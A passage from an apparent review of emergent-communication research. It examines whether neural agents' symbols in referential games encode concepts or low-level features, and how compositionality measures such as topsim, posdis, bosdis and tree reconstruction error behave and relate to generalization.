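### From noise to "no concepts"

Bouchacourt and Baroni conclude that the agents had not extracted any concept-level information during training. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

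1. Random vectors do not depict objects.
2. The agents communicate successfully about random vectors.
3. So the agents have a way of communicating that does not depend on recognizing objects.
4. They communicate about photographs in the same way.
5. So their symbols for photographs do not stand for concepts.

The argument is sound at least in claiming that a concept-free strategy exists. For example, the sender could find the feature on which the target most exceeds the distractor and send a symbol for it, and the receiver could then pick the image with the higher value for that feature. In the same-image game, both agents receive the same vectors, so this strategy works whenever the two images' vectors differ.

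The noise test shows that the agents don't need the features to add up to a real object. But it doesn't show what the features represent, so Bouchacourt and Baroni's suggestion that they are low-level doesn't follow. The noise replaced the output of VGG, and numbers near the top of a vision network can reflect complex properties of an image. Suppose one of the 4,096 numbers is high for furry things. One of two random vectors will have a higher value for it, so a sender whose symbol means "the furrier one" would also succeed on noise.

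The assumption that the agents treat photographs like noise is the weakest step, and the researchers' own table counts against it. If the symbols reflected only accidental details of one photograph, a receiver looking at a different photograph would be right half the time. Agents trained on the different-image game were right 83 percent of the time. Even agents trained on identical images reached 72 percent, though their game gave them no reason to learn anything more general. The symbols must therefore depend partly on features that photographs of the same concept share. These features could still be simple, such as the blue common in pictures of dolphins.

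Success in this game is therefore not evidence that symbols stand for concepts, because in the noise test agents succeeded without using concepts. Showing the agents different photographs makes the shortcut of using low-level features less reliable but does not remove it, since they still score 87 percent on noise.

### Training from pixels

The agents in the 2018 experiment relied on a vision network trained on human labels. In *Interpretable agent communication from scratch*, Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni (2021) trained the whole system from pixels without labels. The sender sees only the target and chooses one of 2,048 symbols. The receiver must then find the target among 128 photographs, so chance accuracy is 0.8 percent.

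The main change was data augmentation, a technique from self-supervised learning, in which networks learn from unlabeled images. The program randomly crops, recolors and blurs each photograph separately for each agent, so the two never see quite the same picture. This resembles the different-image game but doesn't require sorting photographs by concept. Dessì and colleagues trained agents with and without augmentation, and with separate vision networks or a shared one. They also repeated the noise test, this time with images of random pixels.

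| Training | Photographs | Photographs altered separately for each agent | Noise | Association with categories (nMI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same view, separate networks | 91.2% | 1.9% | 43.4% | 0.50 |
| Same view, shared network | 92.8% | 0.9% | 84.7% | Not above chance |
| Different views, separate networks | 81.5% | 65.6% | 0.8% | 0.58 |
| Different views, shared network | 82.2% | 64.4% | 0.8% | 0.56 |

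Agents trained on identical views did better on ordinary photographs, but they could also communicate about noise. The third column is more informative than the noise result because it tests agents on real photographs, with each agent seeing its own altered version. Agents trained on identical views fell almost to chance on this test, so they must have been relying on details that cropping, recoloring or blurring destroys. The 2018 argument lacked this evidence of what the agents use when they communicate about photographs rather than noise.

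Linear probe results were consistent with this. The probe, trained to classify objects from the sender's visual features, was less than 5 percent accurate for agents trained on identical views and 59 to 60 percent accurate for agents trained on different views. A probe on SimCLR, a leading self-supervised method at the time, was 60.6 percent accurate.

The last column shows normalized mutual information (nMI), which is the mutual information between symbols and object categories divided by the average of their entropies. It ranges from 0 to 1, but 2,048 symbols assigned at random to this test set would score about 0.5. The set has about 50,000 photographs in 1,000 categories, so each symbol would cover only about 24 photographs, and knowing the symbol would appear to narrow down the category considerably. Dessì and colleagues used a permutation test, which compares each score with scores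 from shuffled symbols. It confirms that three of the four codes are related to categories, though the relationship is weaker than a score of 0.58 suggests.

The agents with separate networks and identical views are a counterexample to the 2018 argument because they show that a code can work on noise and still carry some information about concepts. Their code worked on noise 43.4 percent of the time, yet their symbols were also significantly associated with categories.

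Symbols from the agents trained on different views often grouped photographs in recognizable ways, though the groups did not match dictionary words. One symbol covered birds on branches, another covered dogs indoors, and another covered things that glow in the dark. These groups carried over to new categories, and the agents with separate networks still found the target 72 percent of the time among photographs of objects they had not trained on.

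### Pretrained agents at chance

In two later studies, agents with pretrained vision networks did not seem to rely on low-level features. Dessì and colleagues retrained the informed sender from the original image game with 127 distractors and a different pretrained network, ResNet-50. Without augmentation, the agents found the target in 31.2 percent of games with photographs and 0.8 percent of games with noise, which is chance level. Mahaut, Franzon and colleagues (2023), in *Referential communication in heterogeneous communities of pre-trained visual deep networks*, kept the weights of seven existing vision networks unchanged and trained only small layers for sending and receiving messages. The main experiments used messages of 16 or 64 continuous numbers instead of symbols. With 63 distractors, average accuracy was between 95 and 99 percent on photographs, and all the pairs were at chance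 on noise.

Bouchacourt and Baroni's 2018 test added noise after the vision network, while the later tests added it to the pixels, so it had to pass through the network first. A network trained on photographs may convert all images of random pixels into nearly the same vector. The sender would then have no differences to describe, so any code would fail, whether or not it was conceptual. Comparing the network's outputs for different noise images would show whether this happened. Dessì and colleagues don't explain why their result differs from the 2018 one, and the number of distractors and the vision network also changed between the two studies.

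Random pixels are also a poor test for some simple codes. Average brightness is a low-level property, but it hardly varies between 224-by-224 images of random pixels, because the bright and dark pixels cancel out. A sender that described only brightness would therefore fail on noise too. Failure on noise shows that a code doesn't depend on fine pixel detail, but it doesn't show that the code describes objects.

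Mahaut and colleagues looked for more direct evidence with a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses each message as a combination of a few features from a set of 1,024. For each feature, they collected the images whose messages were closest to it. The images closest to one feature showed black dogs of several breeds on white backgrounds, and one of them was a drawing. In a separate collection of scenes without dogs, the images closest to the same feature included killer whales and people in black clothes, mostly against white backgrounds such as snow. "Dark shape on a white background" fits all of these better than "dog" does. The researchers suggest that the features may combine simpler properties such as foreground and background color.

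The messages also contained more than the object's category. When all 32 candidates belonged to the same category, such as magpies, pairs of agents with the same vision network and 64-number messages still found the target 47 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent by chance. Turning the images gray, changing their colors or resizing them reduced accuracy much less than blurring them did. Mahaut and colleagues point out that blurring also makes objects hard for people to recognize, but it removes fine texture too, so this result is consistent with messages that encode either concepts or low-level features.

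### Removing the shortcut

Hiding the distractors from the sender rules out comparative codes such as "the furrier one," but not codes for low-level details. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, distinguishes senders that see every candidate from those that see only the target. A sender that sees only the target cannot tailor its message to particular distractors, so the message has to work against distractors in general. In the 2021 experiment the sender saw only the target, and agents trained on identical views with a shared network still scored 84.7 percent on noise.

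Giving the agents different views is the best-supported way to remove the shortcut, at least when they learn to see from scratch. Separate vision networks help much less, cutting success on noise only from 84.7 to 43.4 percent. Adding distractors made agents much more accurate on photographs, but agents trained on different views with just one distractor were already at chance on noise, so the added distractors were not what removed the shortcut.

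Augmentation does not always help. When Mahaut and colleagues applied it to pairs with the same pretrained network and 64-number messages, accuracy fell from 98.6 to 90.2 percent, and from 94.8 to 61.2 percent on unfamiliar kinds of object. They suggest that their vision networks already ignored low-level details, so augmentation only made the task harder.

Designers can also tie symbols to concepts directly. In one experiment, Lazaridou and colleagues had the sender alternate between playing the game and learning the names of 100 kinds of object. Purity rose to 70 percent. When the target was one of the named objects, the sender used the matching symbol 47 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent by chance. This makes the symbols easier to interpret, but their meanings then come partly from human labels rather than emerging entirely from the game.

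### Recent tests of visual content

*Implicit Repair with Reinforcement Learning in Emergent Communication* (2025) runs a test similar to the 2018 noise test. It adds random noise at the same point, the output of a frozen vision network, but keeps the real features underneath. When messages arrived intact, agents that had learned to cope with partly masked ones were no better at handling this noise. The experiment measures how well a code works with damaged input, so it can't show whether the code would work with no real image at all.

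Omoto and Taniguchi (2026), in *EmCom-Diffusion*, tried to recover images from messages. They trained an image generator on pairs of photographs and eight-symbol messages, then used a vision network trained without any language to compare its output for new messages with the original photographs. The average similarity, where 1 means identical, was 0.247 for real messages, 0.022 for random ones and 0.438 for human captions. The messages therefore carry visual content, including content that topographic similarity can miss. Omoto and Taniguchi acknowledge that the score doesn't show whether that content is object identity, layout or texture.

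They also showed that accuracy depends on how similar the distractors are to the target. With 99 random distractors, the receiver found the target 96.6 percent of the time. With the 99 most similar photographs as distractors, the same receiver, using the same messages, found it 63.8 percent of the time. High accuracy against random distractors may therefore require only a coarse description.

*Emergent Communication between Heterogeneous Visual Agents through Decentralized Learning* (Ochiai, Nagano and Taniguchi, 2026) used RSA to compare the messages themselves with each agent's visual space. The agents earn no shared reward. Each sees its own altered view of a photograph, and the listener tends to accept a proposed caption if it fits the listener's own visual features better than its current one. The more the agents' vision networks differed, the less visual information their messages conveyed.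 With the most different networks, the captions became coarser and matched one agent's visual space better than the other's. What both agents can distinguish thus limits what a symbol can refer to.

Even symbols that track visible properties may not correspond to single concepts. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026) recorded the symbols agents used in 100,000 interactions about unfamiliar photographs of faces, and compared them with human annotations such as "smiling" and "wearing hat." The symbols matched bundles of correlated attributes. Some of this bundling may come from the photographs, because when two attributes often occur together, a symbol for one will also appear with the other. Testing the sender on pairs of faces that differ in only one attribute would show which attribute it responds to.

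## Measures of compositional structure

Each symbol the agents used for faces covered several attributes at once. A message with several symbols could instead use a separate symbol for each attribute. Lazaridou, Hermann and colleagues (2018), in *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input*, use the usual definition of compositionality, in which the meaning of a larger expression depends on the meanings of its parts and how they combine. Someone who knows the words "red," "blue," "circle" and "square" can understand "blue square" without having heard the phrase before. In a holistic code, a message has meaning only as a whole, so a receiver has to learn each message separately.

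Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, gives a formal version, based on the work of the logician Richard Montague. Let f(x) be the message for x. If x consists of the parts y and z, the code is compositional when

f(x) = f(y) * f(z)

for every such x, where * is a fixed way of combining messages, such as writing one after the other. A code either meets this condition or fails it. Trained agents' codes often have some regular structure with exceptions, so researchers use scores that measure the degree.

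Three small codes for the same four objects show how these scores work:

| Object | Language 1 | Language 2 | Language 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | ac | ac | ac |
| Red square | ad | ad | da |
| Blue circle | bc | bd | cb |
| Blue square | bd | bc | bd |

In each of these languages, no two objects share a message, so a receiver that knows the language can always identify the object. In Language 1, the first symbol gives the color and the second gives the shape. In Language 2, the first symbol also gives the color, but c means "circle" after a and "square" after b. In Language 3, each symbol has one meaning (a is red, b is blue, c is circle, d is square), but the color comes first in two messages and last in the other two.

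### Topographic similarity

Topographic similarity (topsim), which Henry Brighton and Simon Kirby proposed in 2006, measures whether similar meanings have similar messages. The score is the Spearman correlation between the pairwise distances among meanings and the pairwise distances among the corresponding messages, which makes it a form of representational similarity analysis. The distance between two meanings is often the number of attributes that differ. The distance between two messages is usually the edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other.

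| Pair | Attributes that differ | Edits, Language 1 | Edits, Language 2 | Edits, Language 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle, red square | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Red circle, blue circle | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Red circle, blue square | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Red square, blue circle | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Red square, blue square | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Blue circle, blue square | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In Language 1 the edits match the attributes exactly, so topsim is 1.

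Language 2 takes more work because of the ties. The formula used for the photographs of dogs and a car is exact only when no ranks are tied, so here the ranks have to be correlated directly. The four distances of 1 share rank 2.5 and the two distances of 2 share rank 5.5. Subtracting the average rank, 3.5, leaves u = −1 for each distance of 1 and u = 2 for each distance of 2. With u for the meanings and v for the messages,

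topsim = Σuv / √(Σu² Σv²).

Both sums of squares are 4 × 1 + 2 × 4 = 12. The product uv is 1 for two of the pairs and −2 for the other four, so the products sum to −6. Topsim is therefore −6/12, or −0.5.

In Language 3, every pair of messages is two edits apart, so all the ranks are equal and v is always 0. The formula then becomes 0/0, so topsim is undefined.

Random codes get extreme scores in a language this small, so a score of −0.5 does not show that a code is worse than random. There are 24 ways to assign the messages ac, ad, bc and bd to the four objects. Eight have a topsim of 1 and sixteen have −0.5, so a random code averages 0 and has a one-in-three chance of a perfect score. *Catalytic Role Of Noise And Necessity Of Inductive Biases* (2021) uses the expected score of random one-to-one codes as a baseline, and puts it at no more than 0.2 for two-symbol messages and a five-symbol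 alphabet. The average would be exactly 0 if the calculation compared only different objects, but it probably also compares each object with itself, which always gives two distances of zero. Including those pairs raises the expected score to about 0.16.

Trained agents can score low enough for such details to matter. Lazaridou, Hermann and colleagues trained agents to name everyday objects described by 573 attributes, and measured a topsim of 0.13 when messages had at most two symbols and 0.26 when they had at most ten.

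### Positional and bag-of-symbols disentanglement

Topsim gives little indication of how a code combines its symbols. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020), in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, introduced two measures that each look for one particular method. Positional disentanglement (posdis) measures how far each position in the message carries information about only one attribute:

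posdis = (1/L) Σⱼ [ I(sⱼ; a₁) − I(sⱼ; a₂) ] / H(sⱼ).

Here L is the message length, sⱼ is the symbol in position j, a₁ is the attribute that shares the most information with it, and a₂ is the runner-up. The sum leaves out positions that never vary. For the three languages, in bits:

| | H(s) | I(s; color) | I(s; shape) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language 1, position 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Language 1, position 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
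| Language 2, position 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Language 2, position 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Language 3, position 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Language 3, position 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Averaging over positions gives a posdis of 1 for Language 1, 0.5 for Language 2 and 0 for Language 3. In Language 3, either position alone identifies the object, so each is equally informative about both attributes and the difference is zero.

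Bag-of-symbols disentanglement (bosdis) ignores order and counts symbols:

bosdis = (1/V) Σᵥ [ I(nᵥ; a₁) − I(nᵥ; a₂) ] / H(nᵥ),

where V is the size of the vocabulary and nᵥ is the number of times symbol v occurs in the message. In Language 1, a occurs once in each message for a red object and never in the others. Its count has 1 bit of entropy and carries 1 bit about color and none about shape, so it scores (1 − 0)/1 = 1. The other three symbols also score 1, and so does the language. In Language 3 the counts are the same as in Language 1, so bosdis is again 1. In Language 2, a and b score 1, but c occurs in the messages for the red circle and the blue square and so reveals neither color nor shape by itself. The same is true of d, and bosdis is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.5.

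Both measures underrate Language 2 because they examine one symbol at a time. Its second symbol alone has no mutual information with shape, but it has 1 bit once the first symbol is known. Pooling similarly hid the receiver's reliance on messages in the copying-and-reversing game.

A code can also score high on posdis and low on bosdis. Suppose the messages for the four objects are aa, ab, ba and bb, so that a means "red" in first place and "circle" in second. Topsim and posdis are both 1. The count of a in the four messages is 2, 1, 1 and 0, which has an entropy of 1.5 bits and half a bit of mutual information with each attribute. The difference between the two mutual information values is zero, and the same is true for b, so bosdis is 0.

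### Attributes, distances and positions

All these scores depend on the researcher's list of attributes. If red circles and blue squares were edible and the other two objects poisonous, agents might have good reason to describe objects by color and edibility. With those two attributes, Language 2 scores 1 on all three measures, while Language 1 drops to −0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. A low score can therefore mean that the code has no structure, or that its structure is based on attributes the researcher didn't list. The risk of confusing the two is greatest when agents learn from images and nobody knows which properties they distinguish.

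Topsim also depends on the choice of distance. If the message distance counted the symbols that two messages do not share, regardless of order, Language 3's topsim would go from undefined to a perfect 1. *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations* (Elberg, del Rio and colleagues, 2025) uses the Hamming distance, which counts the positions where two messages differ. *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties* (2026) also uses it for messages, but measures the distance between meanings by the size of the difference between property values, so a value of 1 is closer to 2 than to 4.

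That paper also changes posdis, dividing by the largest mutual information instead of the entropy. Suppose a sender picks at random between two symbols for red and between two others for blue. The position has 2 bits of entropy and carries 1 bit of information about color, so it scores 0.5 on the original formula and almost exactly 1 on the new one. Scores published under the same name are therefore not always comparable. *Emergent Language* (Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, 2024), a review of 181 publications, gives the incorrect use of established metrics as one reason the field needs a common taxonomy.

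Another assumption is that a single symbol or position is the right unit of meaning. Chaabouni and colleagues built a language that spends two positions on one attribute with four values and a third position on the other attribute. Its posdis is 1, but its topsim is only 0.82 because changing one attribute sometimes changes two symbols. Its bosdis is 0.42.

The problem is worse when symbols work like letters. *Discovering Properties of Inflectional Morphology in Neural Emergent Communication* (Gilberti, Storks and Dai, 2025) built artificial languages with eight-character messages from an alphabet of only nine characters, so most attribute values needed a word of several characters. A language that joined these words together was fully compositional but scored 0.63 on topsim and 0.08 on bosdis. Bosdis was low because the same characters appeared in many words, just as knowing that an English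 phrase contains an "e" tells you little about its meaning.

One remedy is to divide messages into words before scoring them. Gilberti and colleagues tried two algorithms that do this on samples of real verb forms and checked whether the resulting pieces had a higher bosdis than single characters. They did in up to 76 percent of the Spanish samples but at most 8 percent of the Arabic ones. Both algorithms look for unbroken strings of characters, but Arabic often inserts grammatical information into the root of a word.

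Languages also fuse attributes. The Spanish ending *-amos*, for example, marks first person, plural and present tense together. To detect fusion, Gilberti and colleagues treat each pair of attributes in turn as a single attribute and recalculate topographic similarity (topsim). For an artificial language with fused attributes, the best pairing raised topsim from 0.24 to about 0.41.

### Tree reconstruction error

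Andreas's tree reconstruction error (TRE) measures how closely a compositional code can imitate the agents' code. The researcher chooses a way of combining pieces, *, and a distance δ between messages. An algorithm then looks for the piece to assign to each attribute value, such as "red," so that the combined pieces come as close as possible to the real messages. If f̂(x) is the best imitation of the message for x,

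TRE = (1/n) Σ δ( f(x), f̂(x) ),

averaged over n objects. Zero means that the code is perfectly compositional under the chosen *.

For the three languages, suppose each piece is one symbol, * puts the color's symbol before the shape's, and δ counts wrong symbols. Language 1 has an error of 0. In Language 2, whichever symbol stands for "circle" is right for one circle and wrong for the other, and the same is true for squares. Two symbols are therefore wrong across four messages, which gives an error of 0.5. In Language 3, this happens for both colors and both shapes, so four symbols are wrong and the error is 1.

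These results depend on *, the rule for combining pieces. If * also swaps c and d after b, Language 2 has an error of 0. Andreas proves that when every object has its own description, then for any code, even a random one, some choice of * brings the error to zero. The researcher therefore has to restrict * in advance. For messages made of symbols, Andreas used θ * θ′ = Aθ + Bθ′, where the algorithm learns the matrices A and B along with the pieces.

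The choice makes TRE more flexible than the other measures. Korbak, Zubek and Rączaszek-Leonardi (2020), in *Measuring non-trivial compositionality in emergent communication*, call a code trivially compositional if the meaning of a message is just the overlap of its parts' meanings, as "red circle" picks out the things that are both red and circles. Much of human language doesn't work this way, since "good cook" doesn't simply mean someone who is good and is a cook. They wrote nine codes by hand, of which one was trivial, six were non-trivial and two had no compositional structure. One of the non-trivial codes numbers the colors and shapes and sends their difference and their sum as its two symbols, so each symbol depends on both attributes. Of seven measures, including topsim, posdis and bosdis, only TRE with a linear * rated all six non-trivial codes as highly compositional. When they replaced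 the linear * with a small neural network, even the random code looked compositional.

The linear version would still fail on Language 2. Under linear composition, color and shape each add their own amount to the preference for c over d in the second position. The preferences for the red circle and the blue square must then add up to the same total as those for the red square and the blue circle. Language 2 uses c for the first two objects and d for the others, so the first total would have to be positive and the second negative.

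TRE also gives a perfect score to a sender that always sends the same message, because identical pieces reproduce that message exactly. Among 100 pairs of agents that Andreas trained, those with lower error tended to earn less reward (r = 0.57 between error and reward), largely because of trivial codes like this. A low TRE is therefore informative only for agents that communicate successfully. To check the measure, Andreas compared it with human ratings of how compositional English noun pairs are, which are high for "graduate student" and low for "gravy train." Pairs with lower error tended to get higher ratings, but the correlation was modest (−0.34).

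### Synonymy, homonymy and word order

Human languages are full of variation that would lower these scores. English has several verbs for loving someone and several meanings for "bank," and Basque allows a sentence's words in different orders. Conklin (2025), in *Information Structure in Mappings*, therefore measures variation separately from compositionality. The measures run from 0 for none to 1 for the maximum. For an attribute value v, such as red,

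synonymy(v) = minₚ H(sₚ | v) / log V,

where sₚ is the symbol in position p. This is 0 if some position always has the same symbol for red, and 1 if every position is equally likely to have any symbol. Homonymy reverses the direction. For a symbol in a given position, it is the entropy of the attribute's values given that symbol, divided by its maximum. In Language 2, c in second place leaves circle and square equally likely, so its homonymy for shape is 1.

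Word-order freedom measures whether an attribute lacks a fixed position. It averages H(sₚ | v) over all values of the attribute at each position, takes the lowest of these averages, and divides it by log V. Entanglement compares the averages for two attributes and is high if they are similar at every position.

| | Language 1 | Language 2 | Language 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonymy | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
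| Word-order freedom | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Entanglement | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Language 3 has no synonyms, since only a means "red," yet its synonymy is 0.5. Red objects have a or d in the first position and c or a in the second, so either position has 1 bit of entropy out of a possible 2. Synonymy is calculated from one fixed position for "red," so a change of order is counted as a change of word. Entanglement is also misleading, because it is 0 for Language 2 even though that language's second symbol can't be understood without the first.

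Synonymy and word-order freedom are almost the same measure. Both are calculated from the same entropies, but synonymy uses the best position for each value separately, while freedom uses the best single position for the whole attribute. Freedom therefore can't be lower than synonymy, and in practice it is barely higher. Conklin's smallest agents scored 0.46 on synonymy and 0.49 on freedom, and the largest scored 0.63 and 0.66. Elberg and colleagues applied the measures to seven training methods on two sets of images, and the two scores never differed by more than 0.012. They found no clear trend across the image sets, and they object that all four measures assume each meaning is encoded in a single position.

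### Agreement in trained agents

Chaabouni and colleagues compared topsim, posdis and bosdis on codes that agents had developed in reconstruction games. The inputs had two to four attributes with 4 to 100 values each, and the vocabulary and message length also varied. Across all successful runs, the Spearman correlations were:

| Measures | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Topsim and posdis | 0.08 |
| Topsim and bosdis | 0.38 |
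| Posdis and bosdis | 0.31 |

All three correlations are statistically significant, but even in the strongest, one measure's ranking accounts for only about 14 percent of the variation in the other's. Ranking these codes by posdis would barely help predict their ranking by topsim.

Some of the disagreement may come from combining different games. Topsim and bosdis both fell as the number of possible messages grew, which could make them look more alike than they are and obscure how either relates to posdis. Topsim and posdis seem to agree more closely within a single game that had two attributes of 100 values and three-symbol messages. Each had a correlation of 0.87 with how quickly a new receiver learned the code, so their correlation with each other must be at least 2 × 0.87² − 1, or about 0.51. This covers only codes that worked well on new combinations of attributes, but it shows that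 the figure of 0.08 doesn't apply within every game.

Researchers still choose different measures. *CtD* (2026) reports five, including posdis and bosdis. *Evolving language compositionality in a frequency-structured meaning space* (2026) finds the one signal bit that best predicts each bit of the meaning, which again assumes that every fact has its own place in the message. *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language* (2025) searches messages for recurring pieces and their meanings, so the unit does not have to be fixed in advance. In the emergent languages it examined, most pieces tended to carry a single meaning, which suggests some compositional structure. The number of meanings per piece had no obvious correlation with topsim.

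## Whether compositional languages generalize better

Researchers measure compositional structure partly because they expect it to help agents communicate about things they have never seen. Agents that use Language 1 could describe their first blue square by combining b for "blue" with d for "square," while agents with a holistic code would have no such parts to reuse. Lazaridou and Baroni explain that researchers therefore regarded compositionality as necessary for a language to generalize at scale.

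Some researchers went further and treated generalization as the test of compositionality, as Satwik Kottur and colleagues did in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (2017). Their agents talked over several rounds about a very small set of objects and had trouble with new combinations of attributes. Kottur and colleagues thought that having too many messages available made this worse. But if a code counts as compositional because it succeeds on new combinations, then compositional codes generalize better by definition. Testing whether they do requires a measure of structure that doesn't depend on test accuracy.

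### Input variety

Chaabouni and colleagues compared three such measures (topsim, posdis and bosdis) with test accuracy in their reconstruction games. They trained each pair of agents on 90 percent of the possible attribute combinations and tested it on the remaining 10 percent. They counted only pairs that got more than 99.9 percent of the training inputs right.

Test accuracy correlated strongly with the number of possible inputs (0.86). With two attributes of 10 values each, agents got none of the new combinations right, and making the networks smaller to prevent memorization didn't help. With two attributes of 100 values each, many pairs of agents were almost perfect. Chaabouni and colleagues therefore warn against concluding from very small worlds, such as the one Kottur and colleagues used, that ordinary networks can't generalize.

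A larger world also provides more training examples. To separate the effect of world size from the effect of more examples, the researchers drew 10,000 objects from worlds of different sizes and again trained on 90 percent of them.

| Values per attribute | Share of the world sampled | Average training examples per value | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 90 | 92.7% |
| 140 | 51% | 64 | 66.7% |
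| 200 | 25% | 45 | 22.8% |

They conclude that variety matters, because an agent that sees a value paired with many values of the other attribute can learn that the two attributes are separate. The experiment rules out the total number of examples as the full explanation. But each new pairing also gives the agent one more example of the value, so the agents in the larger worlds had less practice with each value as well as less variety.

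The agents also needed more possible messages than a perfectly compositional code would. In worlds of at least 625 objects, the smallest channel that worked had on average 5.9 times as many possible messages as there were objects. Enlarging the channel further did not reduce test accuracy, contrary to what Kottur and colleagues had suggested.

### Four settings out of 141

Chaabouni and colleagues then checked whether more compositional languages generalized better within each combination of world size, vocabulary and message length. At least one of the three measures correlated significantly with test accuracy (p < 0.01) in only 4 of 141 combinations.

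This count is weaker evidence than it looks. Most settings had at most ten successful runs, and with ten runs a correlation must be nearly 0.8 to reach that level of significance. Many settings could therefore have a moderate correlation that did not reach it.

The individual languages are more convincing evidence. In the setting with two attributes of 100 values each and three-symbol messages, languages with test accuracy above 98 percent had posdis scores from 0.02 to 0.72, bosdis scores from 0.03 to 0.40 and topsim scores from 0.11 to 0.64. A high score on any given measure therefore isn't necessary for generalization.

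To test whether a high score is sufficient for generalization, the researchers pooled the languages from all the settings and, for each measure, selected those that scored above 0.5. Test accuracy exceeded 80 percent for 90 percent of the languages selected by posdis, 50 percent of those selected by bosdis, and 11 percent of those selected by topsim. They describe posdis as sufficient for generalization, though one in ten of the languages it selected did not exceed 80 percent accuracy.

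The low figure for topsim may come from pooling languages from worlds of different sizes. Topsim tends to be higher when fewer messages are available, and a few messages can describe only a small world. So many of the languages with high topsim probably came from small worlds, where agents rarely generalized, whatever code they used.

### A decoded language

One language from the three-symbol setting had a posdis of 0.70 and a test accuracy above 99 percent. Its vocabulary had 100 symbols, so two-symbol messages would have been enough to identify any of the 10,000 objects. To find out what each of the three symbols contributed, Chaabouni and colleagues shuffled the symbols in certain positions across all the messages and gave the results to the trained receiver. Guessing would get each attribute right 1 percent of the time.

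| Positions left intact | Attribute A correct | Attribute B correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1% | 3% | 0% |
| 2 only | 1% | 68% | 0% |
| 3 only | 89% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 and 3 | 89% | 69% | 61% |
| 1 and 3 | 100% | 3% | 3% |
| 1 and 2 | 1% | 100% | 1% |

Position 3 mostly encodes attribute A, and position 2 mostly encodes attribute B. Position 1 is almost useless alone, but adding it to either of the others raises accuracy to 100 percent. When only position 1 is wrong, the receiver gets both attributes right 61 percent of the time. This equals the product of its accuracies on the two attributes (0.89 × 0.69), so mistakes about A and B seem to be independent.

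Position 1 resolves ambiguity left by the specialized positions, 2 and 3. The sender uses only 96 different symbols in position 2 and 98 in position 3, so some of the 100 values have to share a symbol. The researchers measured how well a symbol predicts an attribute by the probability of the attribute's most likely value given that symbol. Position 1 predicted an attribute better in messages where the specialized position predicted it worse than usual.

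A shortage of four symbols can't alone explain why accuracy on attribute B falls by 31 points without the right symbol in position 1. Either many symbols in position 2 change meaning with context, or a wrong symbol in position 1 misleads the receiver even when position 2 is clear. Shuffling doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

The researchers ran the same test on a language with a posdis of only 0.05 and equally good generalization. With one position intact, the receiver never got either attribute right more than 8 percent of the time, and with two intact it reached at most 31 percent, so no position encoded an attribute by itself. Rearranging the symbols within each message hurt accuracy just as much, so the receiver was relying on their order.

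The language may still have had a rule. Korbak and colleagues' handwritten code sends the sum and the difference of two attribute numbers. It would also become unreadable if either symbol were wrong, but someone who knew the rule could use it to describe any new combination.

### Variation and the stage of training

Receivers can understand messages for thousands of objects they have never met, which would be impossible if the messages for different objects were unrelated. To explain this, Conklin and Kenny Smith argue that the languages are compositional but full of variation, such as synonyms and flexible word order, which topsim and posdis wrongly count as a lack of structure.

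They trained agents to describe 15,625 simple sentences, such as "Ollie loves Osgood," built from 25 subjects, 25 verbs and 25 objects. Each message had up to six letters. They used an ordinary test set and a second one designed to combine familiar words in ways as different as possible from those in training. They trained 20 pairs of agents in each of three sizes.

| Units in the hidden layer | Ordinary test | Harder test | Average variation (0 to 1) |
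|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 97.5% | 72.9% | 0.50 |
| 500 | 97.7% | 82.1% | 0.56 |
| 800 | 97.5% | 81.3% | 0.69 |

Larger networks developed more variable languages, but network size had no significant correlation with accuracy on the harder test. The researchers then tested the smallest networks after every 100 passes through the training data. Early on, pairs with more regular languages did much better on the harder test, but this link weakened until it was no longer significant. Conklin's explanation is that a language has to become regular enough to generalize, after which further regularity makes little difference.

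Even at their best, the smallest networks differed widely on the harder test, with a standard deviation of roughly 15 points, so the link between regularity and generalization did not fade simply because every pair reached the maximum score. The early link is less certain evidence that regularity causes generalization, because both improve as agents learn, and a pair that learns faster will be ahead on both.

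Part of the disagreement with Chaabouni and colleagues is about definitions. Conklin, like Kottur and colleagues, treats successful generalization as a sign that a language is compositional, so the accuracy figures aren't independent evidence that the languages were compositional. A plot of one language, which had the freest word order of those the smallest networks developed, is better evidence. Verbs tended to come at the start of the message, subjects in the middle and objects at the end, although the letters for a particular word varied. The language had this recognizable structure despite a posdis of only 0.26.

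### Learning a finished language

Compositional structure helps more clearly when a new agent has to learn an existing language. Chaabouni and colleagues ran 30 games with two attributes of 100 values each and kept the sender-receiver pairs with at least 80 percent test accuracy. They then froze the senders and trained new receivers from scratch. In the three-symbol setting, the new receivers learned the more compositional languages faster and understood more of their messages for new combinations of values.

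| New receiver | Correlation of posdis with learning speed | Correlation of posdis with test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same recurrent network as the original | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Recurrent network with a tenth of the units | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Network without recurrence | 0.35 | 0.50 |

Topsim and bosdis gave similar results. The correlations weakened with longer messages, and most were not significant at 12 symbols.

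The correlation of 0.80 with test accuracy is striking because the researchers had used this same setting to illustrate that the original pairs showed no such link. A likely reason for the difference is that an original receiver learns while the code is still forming, so sender and receiver can adjust to each other's irregularities. A new receiver has to learn the finished code with all its exceptions.

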